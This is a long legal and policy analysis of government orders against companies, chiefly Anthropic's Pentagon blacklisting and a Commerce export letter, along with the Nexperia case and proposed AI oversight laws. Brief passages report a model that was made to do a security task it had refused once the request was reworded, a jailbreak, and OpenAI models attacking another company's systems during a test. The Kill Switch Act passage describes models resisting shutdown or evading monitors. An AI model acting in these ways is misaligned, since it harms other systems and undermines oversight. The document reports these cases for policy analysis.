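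That answer is the core of the government's best case. Commanders need to know before an operation that a tool will do what they ask. Testing can't cover every situation, models are opaque, and the supplier keeps changing them. If the supplier also claims a say over lawful military uses, officials may reasonably decide not to wait until a battle to learn how far it will press that claim. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes the point about reliability most clearly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He grants that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business" but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

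Anthropic's best argument is that even if most of that is true, the Pentagon could simply have bought from someone else. Notice & Comment also observes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Amodei had offered to help. Instead, Hegseth announced the outcome before officials had written any findings, and he wanted up to six more months of service from a company he called a danger. Anthropic pointed to that contradiction in its D.C. Circuit motion. It also weakens the claim of urgency, because the Pentagon would not normally keep a product until September if the threat were urgent enough to justify skipping a hearing.

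In its ruling for Hesai, the D.C. Circuit required the government to give notice first unless it showed a specific need for haste. Five weeks later, Katsas's panel accepted a hearing after the fact in Anthropic's case. The cases differ, since Hegseth had reconsidered Anthropic's designation by then, while Hesai had never had a chance to answer the new evidence against it. But an official who has publicly called his decision final is unlikely to reverse it, so reconsideration is a weak substitute for being heard first.

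### The appeals

After September both judgments remained in effect. The 2018 designation kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts for Pentagon work. Lin's injunction protected Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies from Trump's ban and allowed defence contractors to deal with the company in their non-Pentagon work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's discussions of the law pointed to a different kind of threat. That argument will appeal less to the many judges who now give legislative history little weight. Morse, who expects a rehearing, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels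 that had sided with the executive.

The government's Ninth Circuit appeal against the March injunction was still on hold in August, after both sides asked the court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, but under a statute the California case does not involve. Its opinion therefore helps the government little on the meaning of the military law at issue in California, though the government can cite Katsas's finding on motive. If the Ninth Circuit still agreed with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts would have given opposite explanations of why the Pentagon blacklisted the same company in the same week, and the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

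## How firms respond: compliance, bargaining and suits

Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation but obeyed Lutnick's export letter without challenging it in court. It objected to both orders, so the strength of its objection doesn't explain the difference.

A company can comply with a first-use order for as long as it lasts, bargain over it or sue. A company that bargains offers officials something in return for a change to the order, such as a redesigned product or a share of revenue. One that sues asks a judge to suspend or cancel the order. Most companies combine these responses. Nvidia obeyed the Commerce Department's letters while it redesigned chips and lobbied, and Nippon Steel kept its lawsuit going until there was a President willing to make a deal.

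Few companies openly defy an order, mainly because of the penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A blacklist, by contrast, restricts what agencies can buy, so the supplier has nothing to disobey and can challenge it without risking prosecution.

Each day of delay also costs the company sales that it probably can't recover from the government. A company that depends on officials risks more by fighting them, but the kind of dependence matters. A supplier that has already lost the government as a customer has less to protect than an exporter that will need a licence from the same office for its next product. The company must also consider whether a court can review the order at all, and what a win would restore. A judge can cancel a blacklisting but can't make anyone buy from the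 company, and the agency may issue a better-argued order the following month.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that an order stops a company from selling a product that earns $10 million a day. If the company complies and bargains, and officials lift the order after 30 days in return for concessions worth $50 million, the total cost is $350 million.

If a firm sues, it obeys the order while it waits, spends $5 million on lawyers and has an even chance of winning. If it loses, it must then start bargaining, at the full cost. If it defies the order, it keeps its sales but has an even chance of losing in court. Losing costs it $3 billion in fines, refused licences and departing customers, and it must still bargain afterwards.

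The second column of figures assumes that officials would hold out for 200 days before settling.

| Expected cost, in millions of dollars (illustrative) | Officials settle in 30 days | Officials settle in 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and bargain | 350 | 2,050 |
| Sue, with a ruling after 30 days | 480 | 1,330 |
| Sue, with a ruling after 60 days | 780 | 1,630 |
| Defy | 1,675 | 2,525 |

When officials will settle quickly, complying is cheapest. Even with a ruling in 30 days, the company would need about an 87% chance of winning for a suit to cost less. With a ruling in 60 days, suing costs more even if the company is certain to win, because it loses more while waiting for the ruling than it would by settling. When officials won't settle, suing is cheaper than complying on either timetable. Defiance costs the most in both columns, even before counting the risk of prison.

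The calculation assumes that officials won't talk to a company that is suing them. If they kept talking, a suit would cost little more than the lawyers' fees and might improve the terms. Pentagon officials did keep discussing Mythos with Anthropic during its suit over the designation, so the assumption is sometimes wrong. But a company has to guess beforehand how officials will react, and one that depends on their licences will probably assume they'll stop talking.

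### Why Anthropic sued in March and obeyed in June

Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's reasons for the March suit at the time, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He wrote that the designation was not "legally sound" and that the company saw "no choice but to challenge it in court". He argued that the military statute exists to protect the government, not to punish a supplier, and that it requires the government to use the least restrictive means. He also offered the Pentagon Claude at nominal cost during a transition, and apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute.

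He had said that most customers were unaffected, and the D.C. Circuit later cited that reassurance against Anthropic. Any company in this position must calm its customers and, at the same time, convince a judge that it is being badly harmed.

In June Anthropic called the export order a "misunderstanding" and said it was working to restore access, without mentioning a lawsuit. Over the following weekend it sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026). The company has not publicly explained why it didn't sue, but the circumstances suggest several reasons.

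Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed, and it could not challenge the order under the APA. Forecast International doubted that the order would survive a challenge, partly because Commerce had not relied on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger, but that objection depends on the APA. Anthropic could still have claimed retaliation, because that claim rests on the Constitution. But Lutnick had cited a specific security concern, and Anthropic had nothing like Hegseth's angry posts to show that Lutnick was punishing it.

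The terms of a settlement also differed. In March the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits, which the company had refused to do under threat. In June Commerce wanted better safeguards and closer cooperation, most of which the company was willing to provide. Anthropic had also said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process, so a suit denying Commerce any such power would have been awkward. The June order lasted 18 days. In March the California judge had granted an injunction 17 days after the filing, so an equally successful suit in June would hardly have been faster.

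### Suits by people the order did not name

If a company won't sue, other people may do so if the order has injured them and a judge could remedy the injury. WeChat users won rulings this way in San Francisco, TikTok creators in Philadelphia, and Tornado Cash users in the Fifth Circuit.

Users who sue can sometimes claim rights that the company lacks. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist publications from abroad by post. In 2020 it held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. WeChat's American users could therefore make a free speech claim that Tencent, its Chinese owner, would have struggled to make. Tornado Cash's pools had no owner who could sue, so their users were the obvious plaintiffs.

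Customers may also make arguments that the company would rather avoid. Legion LegalTech could accuse Commerce of exceeding its powers without worrying about its next export licence. Companies with an interest in the outcome sometimes pay for such suits, as Coinbase did for the Tornado Cash users.

Informal pressure is much harder for outsiders to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users who said officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts lacked standing to sue, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing them. A customer left out of OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 would face the same difficulty, because officials only asked for the limits and OpenAI could say it had agreed to them.

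A win may also help only the person who sued. Judge Beetlestone's 2020 injunction for three TikTok creators covered the whole country, but in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't grant injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. It left open whether judges may cancel an agency's action for everyone under the APA, but that remedy wouldn't help against an export order. If Legion had won, the judge might have let Anthropic serve only Legion.

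Investors have fewer grounds to sue than firms do. A shareholder generally can't sue over harm to the company, because that claim belongs to the company. An investor can sue over an order that applies to the investor directly, such as a forced sale.

### Briefs and open letters

Companies that don't want to sue can file a brief supporting a company that does. A trade association can file one for its members, so that none of them has to confront the government alone, and can tell the court how a ruling would affect companies outside the case. CCIA did this for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, though it didn't change the result.

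Two days after the June export order, security experts published an open letter opposing it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, which addressed the letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to SC Media. By the next day more than 100 people had signed, including some from Adobe and Nvidia (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*). The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", that Chinese models were only months behind, and that the order therefore hurt defenders more than attackers. They also asked for an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks.

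The best technical support for the letter came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave her Amazon's paper to review. The Amazon researchers had taken open-source code with known weaknesses, planted further flaws in new code and asked several models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. When they asked it simply to fix the code, it did, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank in Washington. Moussouris concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Her conclusion is consistent with the experiment as described, but Anthropic chose her as the reviewer.

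Lutnick began to relax the order 12 days after the letter. Anthropic was negotiating with him throughout, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much the signatures influenced his decision.

### Governments abroad

Foreign governments had no say over the June order, although it cut off their citizens and at least one of their own agencies. Within days, *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) described a wider movement for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power that a country controls itself. CEPA said allied governments now know that Washington can cut off access at once and without meaningful recourse. French AI companies were already urging Europe to rely less on American suppliers in January 2025. The order strengthened their argument, but building a competitive model takes years and a great deal of money.

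A government that controls something the other side needs can respond much faster, as China did when the Netherlands used one of its own dormant powers.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, descends from the chip division of the Dutch electronics company Philips. It makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain and relies on its factories in China, Malaysia and the Philippines to cut, package and test the chips.

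The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. At the end of September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list, including Nexperia. According to AP (2025), American officials had already told the Dutch government that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, should be replaced.

On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, issued an order to the chipmaker Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. Parliament passed the law in 1952, during post-war reconstruction, and no government had ever used it, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported. Karremans accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of moving production equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang controlled, and of planning to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites. The order let the minister block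 company decisions that endangered Nexperia's capacity, knowledge or survival, while normal production continued.

Dutch economic affairs minister Karremans insisted in a 2025 letter to parliament (*Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*) that he had become a supervisor and had not taken control of the company.

Like many first uses, the order rested on a sparsely worded law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the Act neither explains the powers Karremans claimed nor sets criteria for using them. Nexperia's owner could ask a court to review the order, but a challenge would not suspend it, according to Baker McKenzie (2025).

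The day after the order, some of Nexperia's directors sought intervention from the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. On 7 October the judges suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes this as an ordinary company law procedure, completely separate from the minister's order.

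That is legally correct, but the state also took part in the case. Its lawyers urged the court to act quickly and warned of a considerable risk that Wingtech would ignore the minister, according to documents described in *Wingtech Appeals Dutch Decision to Take Control of Nexperia* (Sterling and Meijer, 2025).

On 4 October, before the public knew about either measure, China began requiring a licence for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers ran short of chips, and some stopped production. The United States and China announced on 1 November that they had agreed on a way to resume the exports. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, once China was granting permissions, but still required Nexperia to tell him about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites.

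Karremans had used the law to protect Europe's supply of chips, but his use of it led within days to a shortage. He could fairly answer that Europe would otherwise have lost the factories for good, and that by November the court's measures were protecting them. A member of parliament from the pro-European party Volt accepted that he had needed to act, but compared him to a driver who had floored the accelerator without updating the navigation. The member also asked whether he had foreseen China's reaction, and why parliament had heard about the order only on 14 October (Tweede Kamer).

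Wingtech objected to the order on 21 October and 10 November, calling it a disproportionate "deprivation of property" with no legal basis. In January 2026 it pursued arbitration under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands, seeking up to $8 billion, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

Removing the minister's order could not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court's measures rested on different law. On 11 February the Enterprise Chamber kept those measures in place and ordered an investigation. The judges saw signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy without internal consultation as sanctions approached. The minister's order "plays no role in this decision", according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

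In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, in southern China, for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. The court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets. In November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims from that court or face penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

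Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and its Chinese arm, which now operates separately (Nieuws.nl, *Nexperia eist 2 miljard dollar van Wingtech in rechtszaken*, 2026). The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are looking for investors to take a stake, possibly a majority (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Karremans's order was in force for only seven weeks, but Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 93% lower than a year earlier.

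## What the record predicts for a sudden order against an AI laboratory

Karremans suspended his order against Nexperia, and Lutnick lifted his order on Anthropic's models, before any judge had ruled on either. In other cases, judges ruled within weeks. The table lists the first uses in date order, with the number of days from each order to the first ruling. For WeChat and TikTok, the number is the days to the first injunction, because in each dispute a judge had turned down a weaker request the day before.

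| Power | Target | Order | First ruling | Days | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS statute, first order since 1990 | Ralls | 28 Sept 2012 | Feb 2013, mostly for the government | About 150 | Ralls won on due process in 2014 and gave up the wind farms in a 2015 settlement |
| Network-security law of 2014 | Kaspersky | 13 Sept 2017 | May 2018, for the government | About 260 | Congress had already passed a wider ban |
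| CFIUS statute, against an unsigned bid | Broadcom | 12 March 2018 | None | – | Broadcom dropped the bid in two days |
| DPA, for a new product | General Motors | 27 March 2020 | None | – | The company delivered the ventilators |
| IEEPA, against an app | WeChat | 6 Aug 2020 | 19 Sept 2020, against the government | 44 | Biden withdrew the order in 2021 |
| IEEPA, against an app | TikTok | 6 Aug 2020 | 27 Sept 2020, against the government | 52 | Biden withdrew the order in 2021; Congress passed its own law in 2024 |
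| Military-company list | Xiaomi | 14 Jan 2021 | 12 March 2021, against the government | 57 | The Pentagon removed the company |
| Military-company list | Luokung | 14 Jan 2021 | 5 May 2021, against the government | 111 | The government abandoned the listing |
| IEEPA, against software | Tornado Cash | 8 Aug 2022 | Aug 2023, for the government | About 370 | Users won on appeal in 2024 and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025 |
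| Export letter, for AI chips | Nvidia | 26 Aug 2022 | None | – | Commerce turned the letter into a public rule |
| DPA information power | AI developers | 30 Oct 2023 | None | – | Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Nexperia | 30 Sept 2025 | None | – | The minister suspended the order after 50 days |
| Public posts and the military supply-chain statute | Anthropic | 27 Feb 2026 | 26 March 2026, against the government | 27 | Lin cancelled the designation in August; an appeal is pending |
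| Supply-chain law of 2018 | Anthropic | 3 March 2026 | 8 April 2026, for the government | 36 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in September; Anthropic wants a rehearing |
| Export letter, for hosted AI models | Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | None | – | Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days |

Judges ruled on nine of the fifteen orders. The first ruling was against the government in five cases, after 27 to 111 days, and for the government in the other four.

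Some of the winners had more time than Anthropic did in June. The app bans took weeks to come into force and Xiaomi's shareholders had a year to sell, but Lutnick gave Anthropic about 90 minutes.

### Three rival predictions

Lin's judgment is the best evidence that courts check improvised orders. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish a company. The government's haste also helped some earlier challengers win. Ross had ignored the alternative in his own department's memorandum on TikTok, and the Pentagon had listed Xiaomi on the basis of two pages.

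But haste alone can't explain the results. Hegseth signed both designations of Anthropic on the same day, relying on the same memorandum, but only one survived. A hurried order can also survive because Congress takes over, as it did with Kaspersky, or because a statute bars judges from reviewing whether officials reasoned properly, as the Export Control Reform Act does.

People who expect judges to defer when officials cite national security can point to the September ruling on the other designation. The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, and CCIA notes that the court invoked the need for "more deference" on security assessments. In its conclusion, the court treated balancing a new technology's risks as Hegseth's responsibility.

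This prediction is weak because the government cited national security in all nine cases and lost the first round in five. The wording of the statute was a better guide. IEEPA exempts informational materials, and the Pentagon could list Xiaomi only if the company was owned by or affiliated with the Chinese military or a Chinese ministry. The 2018 supply-chain law covers "any person", which gave Judge Katsas much less statutory text to use against Defense Secretary Hegseth. Reporters disagreed about the likely outcome of the Anthropic case even after hearing the judges. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* described a panel that seemed likely to rule against the Pentagon, while Bloomberg Government had the opposite impression of the same May hearing. The panel then ruled for the Pentagon.

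The Fable order is the best evidence that court rulings come too late to matter. Five other orders in the table also ended, or became permanent rules, without a ruling. Importers paid the IEEPA tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court struck them down.

But early injunctions kept TikTok and WeChat running. The March injunction also let Anthropic keep its contracts with agencies outside the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A ruling may also help a later company even if it comes too late for the one that won it. Hesai stayed on the Pentagon's list after its win, but Lin relied on that ruling in Anthropic's case.

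If a company runs its product on servers it controls, a court ruling will probably come too late to stop an order from taking effect, because the company can obey within hours and its customers lose access at once. A judge has a real chance to change the outcome if the order takes weeks to come into force or restricts only what the government buys.

### Barring foreign users

Fifteen orders are too few to give a reliable rate, so the percentages for the five possible orders here are judgements. Each is the chance that a judge would suspend the order within 60 days if officials issued it and the laboratory objected.

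Officials seeking to bar foreign users would most likely send another "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about particular buyers of chip technology, and that one-off private directives may be its only tool unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI. A second letter is therefore quite likely if another serious jailbreak comes to light.

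The government's weakest argument would still be that answering a prompt is an export. A judge might never decide that question, because the Act rules out ordinary APA review.

The chance of a suspension within 60 days is about 10%, with fairly high confidence. Officials are much more likely, at about 75%, to lift or loosen the order themselves in return for commitments, but confidence in this estimate is lower because only the June case supports it directly. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the June order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. If a future model had no rival, officials would have less reason to back down.

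### Supplying a model without usage limits

Only the DPA could compel an unwilling laboratory to sell on these terms, and the part that would allow it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Officials also have easier methods. They can now cite an appeals court ruling that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier for keeping such limits. In June Trump signed a security memorandum that bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). A laboratory that wants defence work will probably accept similar terms without an order.

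If officials issued a Defense Production Act order, it would be most vulnerable under the rule that lets a supplier insist on its regular terms, because no appeals court has ruled on the ways around it. The Act's exemptions from the Administrative Procedure Act mostly concern procedure, so a judge could probably still review whether the order was lawful and properly reasoned. The laboratory could add a retaliation claim if officials had attacked it in public. The chance that a court would suspend the order is about 45%, but confidence in this estimate is low.

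### Retraining a model

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is again the only plausible legal basis for such an order. The government's weakest points would be the Act's lack of clear wording about new products and the objection that the order compels speech. The laboratory could also press a judge to act quickly, since a later win wouldn't get the model back. The chance that a court would suspend the order is about 65% (moderate confidence).

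Officials might do better without issuing the order. On Katsas's reading of the 2018 supply-chain law, the Pentagon could threaten to exclude any supplier whose model refuses too often and leave the company to retrain it. A court would then review only a military purchasing decision, the kind on which judges are most lenient.

### Halting a training run or a release

No existing statute fits an order to stop a training run at a laboratory owned only by Americans. IEEPA and the foreign-investment law apply only where there is a foreign interest. Under the DPA, officials might try to allocate the laboratory's chips to defence work, but they would need an actual defence use for the chips and, under Commerce's current regulations, usually a shortage. A deemed-export letter could take foreign engineers off the project if they handled controlled technology or source code. That could slow the run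 badly, but it would give officials no power over the Americans still working on it.

A President who simply ordered the laboratory to stop would be in much the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills. The chance that a court would suspend the order is about 80%, with moderate confidence, but this administration is unlikely to issue one. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support a coordinated slowdown and that Trump rejects one. Their support might make a laboratory less willing to fight an order that applied to all of them, but a laboratory told to stop while its rivals carried on would almost certainly sue.

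A release is easier to prevent. The Commerce Department could send an export letter the day before the launch, and a laboratory that can't check its users' nationality would have to withhold the model from Americans too. The letter would have the same weak point and limited review as a ban on foreign users, so the forecast is again about 10%, with fairly high confidence.

### Removing a foreign investor

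Officials would use the foreign-investment statute, where the law strongly favours them. Their weakest claim would be that the statute covers a fund with a small, passive stake, but *Ralls* suggests that a court would hear only a due process challenge.

The government can meet that claim by letting the investor see and answer the unclassified evidence first. The chance of a suspension within 60 days is under 5% (high confidence). A sale is the most likely result, perhaps after negotiation over the deadline. The laboratory would have little reason to sue as long as other investors wanted the shares.

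### Why the record may mislead

The fifteen rows describe fewer than fifteen separate events. Trump signed the WeChat and TikTok orders on the same day, the same judge, Contreras, ruled for both Xiaomi and Luokung, and the two designations of Anthropic came from one dispute. If Contreras had taken a narrower view of what Chinese companies could challenge, the government's record would look much better.

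Chinese companies owned four of the five targets that won early injunctions. An American laboratory has constitutional rights that a foreign parent may lack, and officials can't easily accuse it of answering to Beijing. But the laboratory sells to the government, needs export licences and hires engineers on work visas, so officials have more ways to pressure it outside court. The one American technology company in the table that openly fought a blacklisting got a split result.

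As with the blacklists, companies tend to sue over weak orders, so their early wins probably overstate how often courts would reject first uses in general. Unchallenged orders may have been lawful, or merely too risky to fight. Some orders never become public, so the total number of first uses is unknown, and the missing ones are mostly cases in which the company gave in.

Anthropic's California win also depended on unusually open evidence of motive in the posts and in Michael's memorandum. Officials who have read Lin's opinion can keep their anger out of the record in the next case. If they do, the 27 days Anthropic took to get its injunction will be a poor guide to how quickly the next plaintiff wins.

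Faster progress in AI could change how judges weigh the two sides. Rasser wrote in July that other American companies were close to matching Mythos 5. A judge who believes a model can break into computer systems better than nearly any human will hesitate longer before suspending an order than Beeler did over a messaging app. Delay also hurts a laboratory more when its rivals release stronger models every few months. Both make a quick settlement more attractive, so courts may play a smaller part in the next few years than in the last ten.

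### What officials and scholars propose

Emil Michael, the defence official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, sees export controls as a suitable way to deal with AI laboratories. In October 2026 he vowed to use a range of executive tools against laboratories that didn't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited past limits on encryption and on foreigners' use of technology, and named Justice Department enforcement as another tool. Michael said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw the jailbroken model.

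He was speaking as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responsible for the government's relations with the laboratories. The task force had just told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Officially, the administration still favours cooperation. When the White House announced an industry accord in late September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

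Michael is probably right that the threat works, but his remarks could help a future plaintiff. Commerce can send a letter when a product is likely to reach a dangerous user, and a laboratory could cite his words as evidence that officials use the letters to discipline companies. That would support a retaliation claim, which the ban on APA review doesn't block. His encryption example also fits his argument poorly, because the government loosened those controls four months after losing to Bernstein.

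Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to replace improvised orders with a statute and an independent agency that would review powerful models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency could run a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. It would have to get independent validation and publish or file a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. Courts could review the result.

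The agency could also choose a remedy to fit the problem. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability with weak safeguards might justify temporary restrictions. In June Anthropic thought the problem was the first kind and officials thought it was closer to the second, so they would still have disagreed. But an agency with its own tests would have decided the dispute, instead of a cabinet secretary acting a day after Amazon's chief executive passed on his researchers' findings.

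Rasser argues that the agency could judge a frontier model in 72 hours because it would only be checking one specific claim against test results it already held. That is reasonable for a jailbreak that outsiders can reproduce, but the agency would need far more people than the government has now. Commerce's testing centre has roughly 30 staff and has had about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser acknowledges critics' fear that such an agency would fall under the industry's influence, and proposes fixed terms for its leaders and funding from Congress instead of industry fees.

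A narrower proposal is already before Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test (Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026)). The bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred (U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026)). The order would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would have to report it to Congress.

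The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The developer would have to obey in the meantime, and defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. It could go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. These deadlines improve on the June letter, which had none, but they would not get a judge involved any sooner.

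The bill's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers a model that resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or escapes its developers' control, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a developer could argue that an incident like the Hugging Face attack doesn't count. A jailbreak that researchers discover before anyone uses it wouldn't count either, so officials could not have used the bill against Fable 5 in June.

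Neither the bill nor Rasser's emergency orders is aimed at training. Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further by banning superintelligence, pausing the development of advanced AI and creating a federal AI department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It is unlikely to pass under a President who rejects a slowdown, and Garekar expects no significant safety law before a major incident.

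The Kill Switch Act would leave the export statute unchanged, so Commerce could still send a private letter whenever the new procedure seemed too slow or its definition too narrow. A court might infer that Congress meant the specific procedure to displace the general power, much as the Supreme Court read the tobacco laws in 2000. Congress could settle the question by making the new procedure the only way to restrict access to a hosted model.
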